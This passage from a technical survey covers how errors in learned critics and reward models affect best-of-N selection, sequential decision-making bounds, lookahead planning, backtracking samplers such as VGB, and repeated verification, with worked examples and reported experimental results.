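| Reward model | Pairs in the right order | Tail excess (points) | Best pool size | Fall by 32 candidates (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 53.7% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.4% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
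| Starling-7B | 38.7% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |

Only Eurus-7B showed a statistically clear rise followed by a fall. For four of the others, a single random answer was better than any the critic chose. Kwa and colleagues had examined one of the models, Starling-7B, so scores that look light-tailed on ordinary text don't guarantee good choices among programs.

The top-ranked wrong programs looked polished. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more likely to run without syntax errors, define the requested function and include documentation, but less likely to contain examples or checks. These are only correlations, and nobody has shown that the critics rewarded these features.

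The tail excess also depended on which model wrote the programs. For Eurus-7B, it was +13.0 points with programs from Llama-3-8B and −12.7 points with programs from Claude 3 Haiku. Its sign also changed between generators for the other five reward models, so a pool size that is safe for one generator may be harmful for another.

Gui and colleagues used the tail excess to decide when to limit the pool. They split the prompts in half and measured the tail excess on one half. If it was negative, they set a *budget cap*, the pool size between 1 and 32 that worked best on that half, and tested it on the other. Otherwise they kept all 32 candidates. They then swapped the halves. On the six bad pairs, the caps raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 points over best-of-32. The gain remained significant after correction for multiple tests in all but two of these pairs, Skywork-Llama-8B and InternLM2-1.8B.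 Over all 65 pairs, the average gain was 0.85 points, because most pairs needed no cap.

A softer rule, which picks at random among the 32 candidates with higher-ranked ones more likely, did about as well. It gained 9.2 points on the six bad pairs and 0.68 overall.

Rank accuracy, the share of pairs that the critic orders correctly, predicted where a cap would help about as well as the tail excess did. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the tail excess scored 0.983 and rank accuracy 0.972, a difference within the margin of error. The spread of the highest scores, which needs no labels, scored only 0.355. Rank accuracy worked because the six bad critics ordered programs barely better than chance, or worse than chance. It would be less useful for detecting a critic like the simulated one that ordered 82.8% of pairs correctly but still gave worse results beyond 32 candidates.

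## How do critic errors add up over a sequence of decisions?

Best-of-N uses the critic once, on finished candidates. An agent that works step by step may use it dozens of times in one attempt, and each choice determines the state the agent faces next. Small mistakes can therefore accumulate, and one mistake can lead to states where the critic is less accurate.

Let $V^\star(s)$ be the value of state $s$ if the best possible policy continues from there, and let $\hat V(s)$ be the critic's prediction of it. The *action value*

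$$Q^\star(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^\star(s') \mid s,a\right]$$

is the average return from taking action $a$, which earns an immediate reward $R(s,a)$, and then continuing optimally from the next state $s'$. A *greedy* policy puts $\hat V$ in place of $V^\star$ in this formula and takes the action with the highest result.

### A bound on the loss from any state

Singh and Yee (1994) proved in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* that if the critic's error is at most $\varepsilon$ in every state, the greedy policy loses at most $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ from any starting state. This improved an earlier result of Dimitri Bertsekas by a factor of $\gamma$.

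Let $L(s)$ be the loss from state $s$, meaning $V^\star(s)$ minus the true value of $s$ under the greedy policy. With finitely many states, some state $z$ has the largest loss. Let $a$ be the best action in $z$ and $b$ the greedy policy's action, and write $\mathbb{E}_a$ and $\mathbb{E}_b$ for averages over the states that follow each. The greedy policy chose $b$, so

$$R(z,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_a[\hat V] \;\le\; R(z,b) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_b[\hat V].$$

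On the left, $\hat V$ is at least $V^\star - \varepsilon$. On the right, it is at most $V^\star + \varepsilon$. Substituting these gives

$$R(z,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_a[V^\star] - \gamma\varepsilon \;\le\; R(z,b) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_b[V^\star] + \gamma\varepsilon,$$

which rearranges to $Q^\star(z,a) - Q^\star(z,b) \le 2\gamma\varepsilon$. This is the cost of one wrong action followed by perfect play, and the argument so far is the same as for a single choice from a pool.

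The greedy policy doesn't play perfectly afterwards, though. Its loss from $z$ is the cost of the wrong action plus the discounted loss from wherever that action leads:

$$L(z) = \left[Q^\star(z,a) - Q^\star(z,b)\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_b[L] \;\le\; 2\gamma\varepsilon + \gamma L(z).$$

The inequality uses the fact that no state has a larger loss than $z$. Moving $\gamma L(z)$ to the left and dividing by $1-\gamma$ gives the bound.

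Many critics score actions directly, so the agent doesn't have to predict the next state. If such a critic is within $\varepsilon$ of $Q^\star$ everywhere, one wrong action loses up to $2\varepsilon$ of value, and the same steps bound the total loss by $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The numerator no longer has a factor of $\gamma$ because the error applies to the whole action value, including the immediate reward.

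For a task with $H$ steps and no discounting, choosing actions with an action-value critic loses at most $2H\varepsilon$ in return, since each choice loses at most $2\varepsilon$. This limit is uninformative for long tasks. KARL's agents had up to 200 steps, so an error of 0.01 would give a limit of 4 on a task whose return is either 0 or 1. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 over 200 steps would require a critic accurate to 0.00025 everywhere.

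### A tiny error that loses everything

The bound can't be improved without further assumptions. Suppose an agent faces the same choice at every step, with $\gamma = 0.99$. The good action gives a reward of 0.02 and the bad one gives 0. Always taking the good action yields a return of $0.02 \times 100 = 2$. Taking the bad action once and the good one from then on yields $0.99 \times 2 = 1.98$.

Now let the critic score both actions at 1.99. Each score is off by 0.01, or about half a percent. If the agent breaks the tie in favour of the bad action, it makes the same choice at every step and earns nothing. The loss is 2, exactly $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. (If the good action pays 0.0199 instead, a critic with errors of the same size can rank the bad action strictly higher, and the loss is 1.99.)

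A state-value critic can reach its own bound, 1.98, in a similar way. The good action gives a reward of 0.0198 and leads to a state whose value the critic underestimates by 0.01, while the bad action leads to a state whose value it overestimates by 0.01. The same two actions are available in both states.

Singh and Yee warn that an agent can lose little discounted return and still fail at its task. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal 500 steps away. The starting state then has a value of $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.007, so an agent that never reaches the goal loses only about 0.007 in return.

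### Counting only the states the agent visits

The worst state may be one that the agent hardly ever reaches. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved an identity, now known as the performance difference lemma, that replaces the worst state with an average. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average return of policy $\pi$, and let $d_\pi(s)$ be the share of time it spends in state $s$, with less weight on later steps:

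$$d_\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s).$$

The *advantage* $A^\pi(s,a)$ is how much better it is to take action $a$ once and then follow $\pi$ than to follow $\pi$ from the start. For any two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$,

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\left[A^{\pi}(s,a)\right].$$

Taking the greedy policy $\hat\pi$ as $\pi'$ and the best policy $\pi^\star$ as $\pi$ turns this into a formula for the return lost:

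$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\hat\pi}}\left[V^\star(s) - Q^\star(s,\hat\pi(s))\right].$$

The proof follows one run of the greedy policy. Its return is the sum of the terms $\gamma^t r_t$, and

$$V^\star(s_0) - \sum_{t}\gamma^t r_t = \sum_t \gamma^t\left[V^\star(s_t) - r_t - \gamma V^\star(s_{t+1})\right],$$

because every $V^\star$ except the first appears twice with opposite signs. For a given state and action, $r_t + \gamma V^\star(s_{t+1})$ averages $Q^\star(s_t,a_t)$, which gives the formula.

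The return lost is the discounted sum of the selection losses at the states the agent visits. With an action-value critic, each loss is at most the critic's error on the chosen action minus its error on the best one, as with a pool of programs. Suppose the critic causes a selection loss of 0.5 in one state, where the agent spends a thousandth of its discounted time, and none elsewhere. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the return lost is $100 \times 0.001 \times 0.5 = 0.05$. A selection loss of 0.5 requires an error of at least 0.25 on one of the two actions, so the worst-state bound would be 50 or more.

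The average error is taken over the states that the greedy policy visits, and the critic's errors influence which states those are. An agent moves towards states the critic overrates, so it may visit them far more often than they appear in the training data. A low average error on the training data therefore doesn't guarantee a low average error in use.

Kakade and Langford mainly apply the lemma the other way round, to ask how much worse a trained policy is than the best one. That gap depends on how much changing actions would help in the states that the *best* policy visits, and data from the current policy may include few of those states. In one of their examples, an agent walks along a line of 50 states towards a goal, and two of its three actions take it backwards. An agent that acts at random needs about $10^{15}$ steps to reach the goal, and until it does, no action appears better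 than any other.

### When the critic learns from its own predictions

The bounds above start from a finished critic. In practice, training often alternates between critic and policy. In *approximate value iteration*, each round uses the current critic to choose the best action in every state, adds that action's reward to the discounted score of the next state, and fits a new critic to the results. The new critic inherits the old one's errors. If each fit adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$, the critic's total error after each round is at most $\gamma$ times the previous total plus $\varepsilon$, so it can build up to $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Putting this into the Singh–Yee bound gives an eventual loss of at most

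$$\frac{2\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$ this is 198, compared with 1.98 for a finished critic whose total error is 0.01.

Munos (2007), in *Performance Bounds in Lp norm for Approximate Value Iteration*, points out that the extra factor disappears if training converges. The final fitting error is then the critic's *Bellman residual*, the difference between its score for a state and the best reward plus discounted score one step later. If the residual is at most $\delta$ in every state, the greedy policy loses at most $2\delta/(1-\gamma)$. A developer with a simulator can measure the residual state by state without knowing $V^\star$, which the critic's true error depends on. But convergence isn't guaranteed, and Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, warns that these algorithms can settle on poor policies without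 any sign of a problem.

Convergence doesn't always help, because the residual can stay large even when a much better critic exists. *Performance Loss Bounds for Approximate Value Iteration with State Aggregation* (Van Roy, 2006) studies critics that divide the states into groups and assign one value to each group. If the best possible group values have a maximum error of $\Delta$, repeated fitting can produce a critic whose greedy policy loses almost $4\gamma\Delta/(1-\gamma)^2$.

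In Van Roy's example, the agent has a real choice only in state 2, where it can move to state 1 or stay and receive a negative reward. Every action in state 1 has zero reward. All other odd-numbered states give a reward of −0.02 and lead to state 1, and all other even-numbered states give a reward of 0.02 and lead to state 2. The critic has one value for all the odd states and one for all the even states, and the best pair of values is within 0.01 of the true value in every state.

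Suppose there are many states and training weights them equally. In a typical odd state, the agent loses 0.02 and moves to an odd state, which the critic also treats as typical. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the predicted losses add up to 2. Likewise, the critic predicts a gain of 2 from any even state. The greedy agent will therefore accept a loss of up to almost 3.96 per step to stay in state 2, for a total discounted loss of almost 396, when it could have moved to state 1 without any loss.

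If training instead weights states by how often the agent visits them, states 1 and 2 dominate, so both group values are near zero and the agent moves to state 1. Van Roy proves that this weighting removes a factor of $2/(1-\gamma)$ from the bound, with the loss averaged over visited states. But the weights depend on the policy, which depends on the critic, which depends on the weights, so a consistent solution may not exist. Van Roy knew of no algorithm guaranteed to find one in general.

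### Average errors and the states that training covers

Munos also extends the bound to average errors over the training data. Let $\mu$ be the distribution of states in the training data and $\nu$ the distribution of starting states. If each round's root-mean-square fitting error under $\mu$ is at most $\varepsilon$, the root-mean-square loss under $\nu$ is eventually at most

$$\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\sqrt{C}\;\varepsilon, \qquad C = (1-\gamma)^2\sum_{m\ge1} m\,\gamma^{m-1}c(m).$$

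Here $c(m)$ is the largest factor by which any sequence of policies can make a state more likely after $m$ steps than it is in the training data. $C$ has the same role as the coverage coefficient in the best-of-N bounds and, like that coefficient, appears under a square root. For mean absolute errors, the bound contains $C$ rather than its square root.

Munos compares the worst-state and average-loss bounds on a line of $N$ states with a reward of 1 per step at either end. Each move succeeds 90% of the time, and the critic's scores must lie on a straight line. However long the line of states is, the critic's largest error can't be reduced below 0.5, but its mean absolute error can be as low as $2/N$. For 100,000 states and $\gamma = 0.9$, the worst-state bound is 90, although no policy can earn more than 10, while the average-loss bound is about 0.07. The average is small because nearly all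 states are too far from the ends for the reward to matter.

The coefficient can also be infinite. *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (Scherrer, 2018) gives the example of a start state with infinitely many actions, each leading to a different state. No training distribution can keep the probabilities of all those states above a fixed positive number. Language models come close to this case. For any half-finished program, there is a policy that writes it with certainty, so $c(m)$ is at least one divided by the training probability of the rarest draft of that length.

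The data need not cover every possible policy. Kakade and Langford propose an algorithm whose bound depends only on a coefficient that measures how well the training distribution covers the states that the best policy visits. Scherrer shows that this coefficient is never larger than the comparable ones for other methods and may be finite when they are infinite. The algorithm achieves this by mixing only a little of each new policy into the old one, so it may need on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, compared with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ for full updates. Farahmand, Szepesvári and Munos (2010) reduce the coefficient by instead replacing the largest ratio between the two distributions with an average of squared ratios. They also find that errors in later rounds of training matter more than errors in early ones.

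### Why the actual loss is often smaller

In the example where a tiny error made the agent lose everything, the gap between the two actions was 0.02, exactly twice the critic's error. With any smaller error, the agent would have chosen correctly every time and lost nothing. The loss reaches the bound only if, at every step, the gap is just small enough for the critic to rank the actions wrongly.

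Farahmand extends the margin condition from the single-choice case to sequences with two actions per state. If the share of states with a gap of at most $t$ is no more than $c\,t^\zeta$ under the best policy, the average loss is at most

$$C'\,c\,(2\varepsilon)^{1+\zeta},$$

where $C'$ is at least $1/(1-\gamma)$ and grows if other policies spend their time in different states from the best one. With gaps spread evenly between 0 and 1, an error of 0.01, $\gamma = 0.99$ and the smallest possible $C'$, the limit is 0.04 instead of 2. Farahmand proves a weaker version for average errors. With the same gaps, the loss then shrinks in proportion to the root-mean-square error to the power 4/3.

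Clear gaps in value between actions are less common when each action lasts only a moment, because an agent can usually correct one bad action at the next step. In the simulated maze from the earlier section, arriving one step sooner added only about 0.006 to the return. A critic has to be very accurate to rank such brief actions correctly.

Errors can also cancel. The inequalities behind Munos's bounds show that the value lost by a greedy choice depends on how much more the critic overrates the states that follow the chosen action than those that follow the best one. An error shared by all of these states has no effect. Independent errors also average out when an action can lead to many states. For example, if 100 next states are equally likely and their errors have a standard deviation of 0.01, the error in the action's score has a standard deviation of 0.001.

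Even when errors don't cancel, random ones seldom favour the wrong action at every step. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions at each step, and the critic's scores have independent normal errors, drawn anew each time, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The average loss is largest when the actions' true values differ by about 0.011. The critic then ranks the worse action higher 23% of the time, and the agent loses an average of 0.0024 per step, or 0.24 in total at $\gamma = 0.99$. A fixed error that the agent meets repeatedly, as in the worked example, can cause a much larger loss.

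### Looking ahead before using the critic

An agent with a model of its environment can simulate several steps and apply the critic only to the states where the simulation ends. This reduces the influence of the critic's error, since the end state's value counts for only $\gamma^k$ after $k$ steps. Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning*, prove the key fact, that one exact step of planning multiplies the critic's largest error by at most $\gamma$. Planning $k$ steps ahead is the same as acting greedily on a critic that has already had $k-1$ such steps, so the Singh–Yee bound becomes

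$$\frac{2\gamma^k\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

Bhardwaj, Choudhury and Boots (2020), in *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, give a theorem that reduces to $2\gamma^k\varepsilon/(1-\gamma^k)$ when the model is exact. The smaller limit holds if the agent carries out all $k$ planned steps before planning again. Most planners take one step and then replan, and for them the first formula applies. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the limits are:

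| Steps planned | Replanning after every step | Carrying out the whole plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| 10 | 1.81 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.73 | 0.01 |

An example shows why replanning has the worse guarantee. Suppose a good action gives a reward of $2\gamma^k\varepsilon$ and a bad one gives none. The critic overrates a state by $\varepsilon$ if the agent's action $k$ steps earlier was bad, and underrates it by $\varepsilon$ if that action was good. A $k$-step plan with one bad action followed by good ones then ties with a plan of only good actions, because the critic's error at the final state exactly makes up for the missing reward. An agent that replans after every step can take the bad action every time and never get to the good ones, while an agent that carries out the whole plan takes only one bad action in every $k$ steps.

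Both limits require the agent to consider every possible plan, and with two actions per step there are 1,024 plans of ten steps. They also rely on discounting. Without it, an agent with $H$ steps to go that plans $k$ steps ahead can lose up to $2(H-k)\varepsilon$. Planning ahead reduces the number of choices that depend on the critic, but not the loss each one can cause.

The model has to be accurate too. Planners for robots often assume that an object won't roll or slide away when pushed. Bhardwaj and colleagues explain that a robot using such a model can keep overcorrecting until it pushes the object off the table. Their full theorem includes the model's error, whose effect grows with the planning depth. If rewards are between 0 and 1, $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$ are the same as before, and the model's rewards and transition probabilities are off by at most 0.0001, the limit for an agent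 that carries out whole plans falls from 2.99 at one step to 1.20 at about 20 steps, then rises to 1.59 at 100. Since developers rarely know the size of either error, Bhardwaj and colleagues average the predictions from all depths and rely less on the model as the critic improves.

Deeper planning also gives rare critic errors more chances to affect which plan is chosen, as a larger pool does in best-of-N. At $\gamma = 0.99$, discounting over ten steps shrinks such an error by only about a tenth.

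### Games where deeper search chooses worse

In the early 1980s, the computer scientists Dana Nau and Judea Pearl showed that looking further ahead can make a game-playing program choose worse moves. Such programs usually use *minimax*, which scores the positions at the search limit with a critic, then works backwards on the assumption that each player picks their best move.

In a simple model of how this happens, each position has two moves, and the positions at the search limit are wins or losses independently of each other. A position is a win for the player to move if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position. If 61.8% of positions at the search limit are wins for the player to move, the share is the same at every depth. The critic misjudges a random 5% of positions, however deep the search goes.

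In a lost position, both moves leave the opponent winning. The program wrongly classifies it as won if it classifies either of the two resulting positions incorrectly, so the error rate for lost positions almost doubles, to 9.75%, when the program works back one move. Won positions are less affected because some have two winning moves, but the overall error rate grows by about half for every two moves. The table shows the share of correct choices when one move wins and the other loses.

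| Moves searched | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 93% |
| 5 | 89% |
| 10 | 75% |

To prevent this decline, the critic's error rate would have to fall by about a third for every two extra moves.

This is consistent with the lookahead bound, because minimax never increases the *largest* error, though it can increase the share of positions that the program gets wrong. Mistaking a loss for a win is an error of 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the bound allows any loss of performance here. Without discounting, errors in distant positions also count in full.

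Chess programs nevertheless usually play better when they search deeper. Chess has two features that the model lacks: positions a move apart tend to have similar values, and a deep search often reaches checkmates or captures that make the outcome easier to judge.

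## What happens when the critic steers each step of a search?

A critic that steers unfinished work affects which solutions the generator completes, so its errors can add to the generation loss as well as the selection loss. The previous section bounded the loss of an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action. Language models usually draw their next step at random instead, and a critic can steer them by changing how likely each step is.

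### Exact values of partial solutions

Suppose the system should draw finished solutions from the distribution

$$\pi^\star(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\omega(y),$$

where $\omega(y)$ is a weight that favours good solutions. On pass-or-fail tasks, the weight can simply be the true return, and the target is then the generator's own distribution restricted to correct solutions. With graded returns, a common choice is $\omega(y) = e^{r(y)/\beta}$, which favours high returns more strongly when $\beta$ is small.

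Let $y_{1:h}$ be the first $h$ steps of a solution with $H$ steps. The value of this partial solution is the average weight of the finished solutions that the generator would make from it:

$$V(y_{1:h}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\omega(y) \mid y_{1:h}\right].$$

On a pass-or-fail task, this is the chance that the generator will finish the draft correctly. (The $V^\star$ of the previous section assumed the best possible continuation instead.)

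Now choose each step with probability

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid y_{1:h-1})\,\frac{V(y_{1:h})}{V(y_{1:h-1})}.$$

These probabilities sum to 1 because the value of a draft is the average of its values one step later. The probability of a whole solution is the product of $H$ such terms. Every intermediate value appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so it cancels. This leaves exactly the target distribution, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\omega(y)/V(\varnothing)$, where $V(\varnothing)$ is the value of an empty draft.

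Steering by exact values can greatly reduce the amount of sampling a search needs. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the generator writes the letters a, b and c with equal probability and a string is correct if it contains no c. A 500-letter string is correct about once in $10^{88}$ attempts, but choosing letter by letter with exact values produces a correct one in about 750 draws.

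Exact values are rarely available, even when finished solutions are easy to check. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding inputs that make a logic circuit output "true". Anyone can check a full set of inputs by running the circuit, but deciding whether a partial set can be extended to one that works is NP-complete, so no fast general method is known. In practice, developers let the generator finish many drafts, record the results and train a critic $\hat V$ to predict them.

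### Small relative errors multiply

With a learned critic, the values in the middle no longer cancel. Let $Z(y_{1:h})$ be the average score one step after the draft $y_{1:h}$. Step-by-step sampling then produces the solution $y$ with probability

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\hat V(y)}{Z(\varnothing)}\;\prod_{h=1}^{H-1}\frac{\hat V(y_{1:h})}{Z(y_{1:h})}.$$

Each factor in the product compares a draft's score with the average score of its continuations. If the two always agree, the product is 1 and only the error on the finished solution matters. Training a critic by regression doesn't enforce this agreement, so up to $H-1$ small discrepancies multiply together.

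In the three-letter example, suppose the critic overrates every draft ending in *a* by 1% and is otherwise exact. Over 500 steps, the string of all *a*'s becomes $1.01^{500} \approx 145$ times as likely as the string of all *b*'s, although the target gives them the same probability. If the critic also underrates drafts ending in *b* by 1%, the factor is about 22,000.

These two strings are extremely rare, though. Most strings contain similar numbers of a's and b's, so the distribution as a whole changes much less. Its total variation distance from the target, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event, is about 0.04 with a 1% error and 0.41 with a 10% error. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this distance grows at least in proportion to the relative error times $\sqrt H$, until it reaches a constant. The error doesn't lower the true return here, because every string without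 a c is correct, but it does reduce the variety of strings the user gets.

In a second example from the same work, steering with the critic does lower the return. The generator writes 0s and 1s with equal probability, the true return is the share of 1s, and the target has a 1 at 73% of positions. The critic gives each draft the exact value the draft had before its last digit. This score is never off by more than a factor of two, but it is the same whether the next digit is 0 or 1, so it can't help choose that digit. Step-by-step sampling therefore writes 1s half the time, and the average return is 0.50 instead of 0.73.

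### A random walk that can backtrack

The late score is still useful because it shows whether the *previous* digit was good. A procedure that only adds digits can't act on this information, so Rohatgi and colleagues also let the system delete its last step. Their algorithm, VGB, adapts a random walk that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum published in 1989.

At a draft $y_{1:h}$, VGB gives each possible next step the weight $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{h+1}\mid y_{1:h})\,\hat V(y_{1:h+1})$, as in ordinary step-by-step sampling. It gives deletion of the last step the weight $\hat V(y_{1:h})$, then picks one of these moves at random in proportion to the weights. (For technical reasons, it also pauses half the time.)

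With the late critic, VGB deletes 41% of the 1s it has just written and 65% of the 0s. More 1s therefore survive, even though the critic didn't help when VGB first wrote them.

This corrects the errors because of how VGB moves through the tree of drafts, in which each draft is linked to its possible continuations. The link between a draft and the shorter draft it extends has weight $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{1:h})\,\hat V(y_{1:h})$. VGB follows links in proportion to these weights, and any such walk visits each draft, in the long run, in proportion to the total weight of its links. A finished solution has only one link. If the system scores finished solutions exactly, that link's weight is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\omega(y)$, so VGB visits finished solutions in exactly the target proportions. Errors on unfinished drafts change how long this takes but not the proportions.

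The search is slow because it can delete steps as well as add them. If the critic's values are exact, the search is equally likely to add a step or delete one, and a walk that moves up and down at random needs about $H^2$ moves to cover $H$ levels. If the critic is always within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the true value, the proof requires about $H^2(1+\varepsilon)^4$ moves per run, ignoring logarithms. A run may also stop at an unfinished draft, so the system may need about $H$ runs. A modification reduces the total to about $H^2$, which is 250,000 moves for a 500-step solution.

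The guarantee depends on *relative* error, so a small absolute error isn't enough. A critic that scores a draft at 0.01 when the draft's true chance of success is 0.001 has a tiny squared error but is wrong by a factor of ten. Suppose the only correct solution is a secret string of 100 binary digits, and the critic gives every draft of up to 50 digits a score of 0 and scores longer drafts exactly. Its largest error is below $10^{-15}$, yet any search must guess more than 50 digits correctly before any draft scores above 0.

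Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a weaker guarantee that requires a limit only on the critic's average relative error and doesn't need exact final scores. The average is over drafts from the *target* distribution. If the generator rarely takes an early step that the target often takes, an average over the generator's drafts would give little weight to the critic's errors after that step, however large. When the average error over the target's drafts is limited, VGB gives most of the target's solutions at least roughly $1/H$ of their target probability. Best-of-N with a reliable final check can then choose among a number of VGB's outputs proportional to $H$. The paper leaves open when ordinary training produces critics this accurate.

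Later work extends the method to other generators. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) covers models that fill in the parts of a text in any order, and *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) covers continuous outputs. In both, critic errors on unfinished work again affect the speed but not the target. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) shows that VGB belongs to a broader class of random walks that can return to earlier states.

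### How often to consult the critic

The usual search methods differ in how many scores they need and whether they can recover from a bad step. In the table, a solution has $H$ steps.

| Method | Drafts scored | Can it undo a bad step? |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N on finished solutions | $N$ | No, but it keeps every attempt to the end |
| Step-level best-of-N | $N$ per step, $NH$ in all | No |
| Beam search, keeping $W$ drafts with $k$ continuations each | $Wk$ per step, $WkH$ in all | Only if another kept draft avoided it |
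| Tree search | Each new draft, up to a budget | Yes, by returning to an earlier branch |
| VGB | Those next to the current draft, at each of about $H^2$ moves or more | Yes, by deleting it |

Beam search can fail even when the critic makes no errors. In an example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the generator writes 20 random binary digits. Strings that start with 1 always have a return of 1/512. Strings that start with 0 have a return of 1 if their last ten digits are all 0, and 0 otherwise. The exact value is 1/512 after a 1 but only 1/1,024 after a 0. Beam search with up to 512 drafts discards every string that starts with 0 and ends with a return of 1/512. Sampling with the same values gives an average return above 1/3. Beam search fails here because the exact value is the average return when the generator finishes at random, whereas beam search keeps choosing among drafts. If the critic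 instead scored each draft by the return of its best possible continuation, beam search would find a string with a return of 1 at any width.

The same authors measured how much it matters how often the critic is used. They trained a small language model on balanced strings of round and square brackets, mostly square, then asked it to complete an opening made only of round brackets. The model succeeded 2.8% of the time. They trained a critic on 10,000 of the model's completions and drew 3,000 new completions with each method. No method had an exact final check.

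| Method | Correct | Different correct strings | Generation steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
| Step-by-step sampling | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
| Best of 8, at every token | 97.5% | 18 | 136 |
| Best of 32, at every token | 92.6% | 1 | 544 |
| Best of 32, every 8 tokens | 89.9% | 70 | 544 |
| Best of 32, every 16 tokens | 58.4% | 130 | 544 |
| VGB | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |
| VGB with momentum | 96.4% | 120 | 78 |

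Frequently choosing the highest-scoring candidate raised accuracy but removed nearly all variety. With 32 candidates at every token, the system found only one correct string and was less accurate than with eight. VGB kept both accuracy and variety high but took 23 times as many steps as plain step-by-step sampling. The version with momentum, which makes the walk less likely to reverse direction, needed far fewer steps. In another test with exact final checks, plain VGB came closer to the target distribution than step-by-step sampling on all 12 openings tried, but the momentum version had no clear advantage.

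Backtracking helped most when the critic could detect a mistake only after the system had made it. In one synthetic task, the critic was slow to learn the pattern that determined whether a digit was right, but the next digit clearly showed whether it was. Part-way through training, the backtracking method VGB found correct strings of 32 to 50 digits faster than step-by-step sampling, and its lead grew with string length.

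Without a way to undo steps, even a simple filter can lead a search into errors. Asked for a one-sentence story without the letter "e", a small language model restricted to tokens without that letter wrote about buying "two hamburgars". The filter blocked the correct ending but couldn't remove the start of the word. A language-model judge found VGB's sentences more coherent. All these tests used short outputs and small generators, and the implementation stopped at the first finished solution, which the proof doesn't cover.

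### Repeated checks also discard good candidates

Another way to deal with an unreliable critic is to ask it several times at each step and drop any candidate it rejects. Sunkaraneni and colleagues analyse a search that draws $k$ candidate steps, runs $m$ checks on each and then chooses among the survivors by majority votes between pairs. Suppose each check rejects a bad candidate with probability at least $d$ and a good one with probability at most $\eta$. If a good candidate wins each of $r$ votes against a bad one with probability at least $\tfrac12 + a$, the chance of a wrong step is at most

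$$p_0 + m\eta + k^2(1-d)^m e^{-2ra^2},$$

where $p_0$ is the chance that the pool contains no good candidate. More checks shrink the last term exponentially but increase the middle one.

A small example shows both effects. Each step offers one good and one bad candidate, and each check rejects the bad one half the time and the good one 1% of the time. The system chooses at random among the candidates that remain, and fails if there are none.

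| Checks per candidate | Good one survives | Bad one survives | Right choice at one step | Ten right choices in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 50% | 74% | 5% |
| 2 | 98% | 25% | 86% | 22% |
| 5 | 95% | 3% | 94% | 52% |
| 10 | 90% | 0.1% | 90% | 36% |
| 20 | 82% | under 0.001% | 82% | 13% |

Beyond about five checks, losing good candidates hurts the search more than removing bad ones helps it, and over ten steps the difference is large. Drawing a new pair whenever both candidates fail would avoid most of this loss but require more drafts. The example also assumes that the checks err independently. Repeating a check has no effect if the critic makes the same mistake every time.

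The measured effect is much smaller. Sunkaraneni and colleagues generated eight patches for each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. They had a critic vote five times on each patch, removed patches with too few positive votes, and used pairwise comparisons to choose among the rest. Without the filter, the system solved 75.8% of the issues. Requiring one or two positive votes raised this to 76.4%, and requiring all five lowered it to 76.0%, a drop of two issues. The test also filtered finished patches, so it provides little evidence about losses that build up over many steps.

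### A critic that did worse than none

The critics so far have scored candidates, but in *The Critic Can Hurt* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a language model recommends what to try next. The task is automated machine learning (AutoML), in which a system searches for the combination of model, data transformation and settings that predicts best on a given dataset. The researchers measured all 96 of these combinations, or pipelines, for each dataset in advance, and each search could test eight. After each test, the language model read the results so far, gave its assessment and named the next pipeline. At the end, the system returned the pipeline with the best validation result.

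The study compared four versions, or arms, on the same pipelines. Two chose at random without a critic, using different seeds. The third used the real critic, and the fourth always took the untried pipeline with the best validation result. Each arm was scored by its AUC (called AUROC earlier) on hidden test data.

With Llama-3.1-8B as the critic, the final pipeline was worse than with no critic on 7 of 8 datasets. The typical loss was about 0.03 in AUC, but on the Adult dataset it was 0.245 (0.68 against 0.93 for random search). The possible gain was much smaller, since a reference search with reliable guidance beat random search by at most about 0.005.

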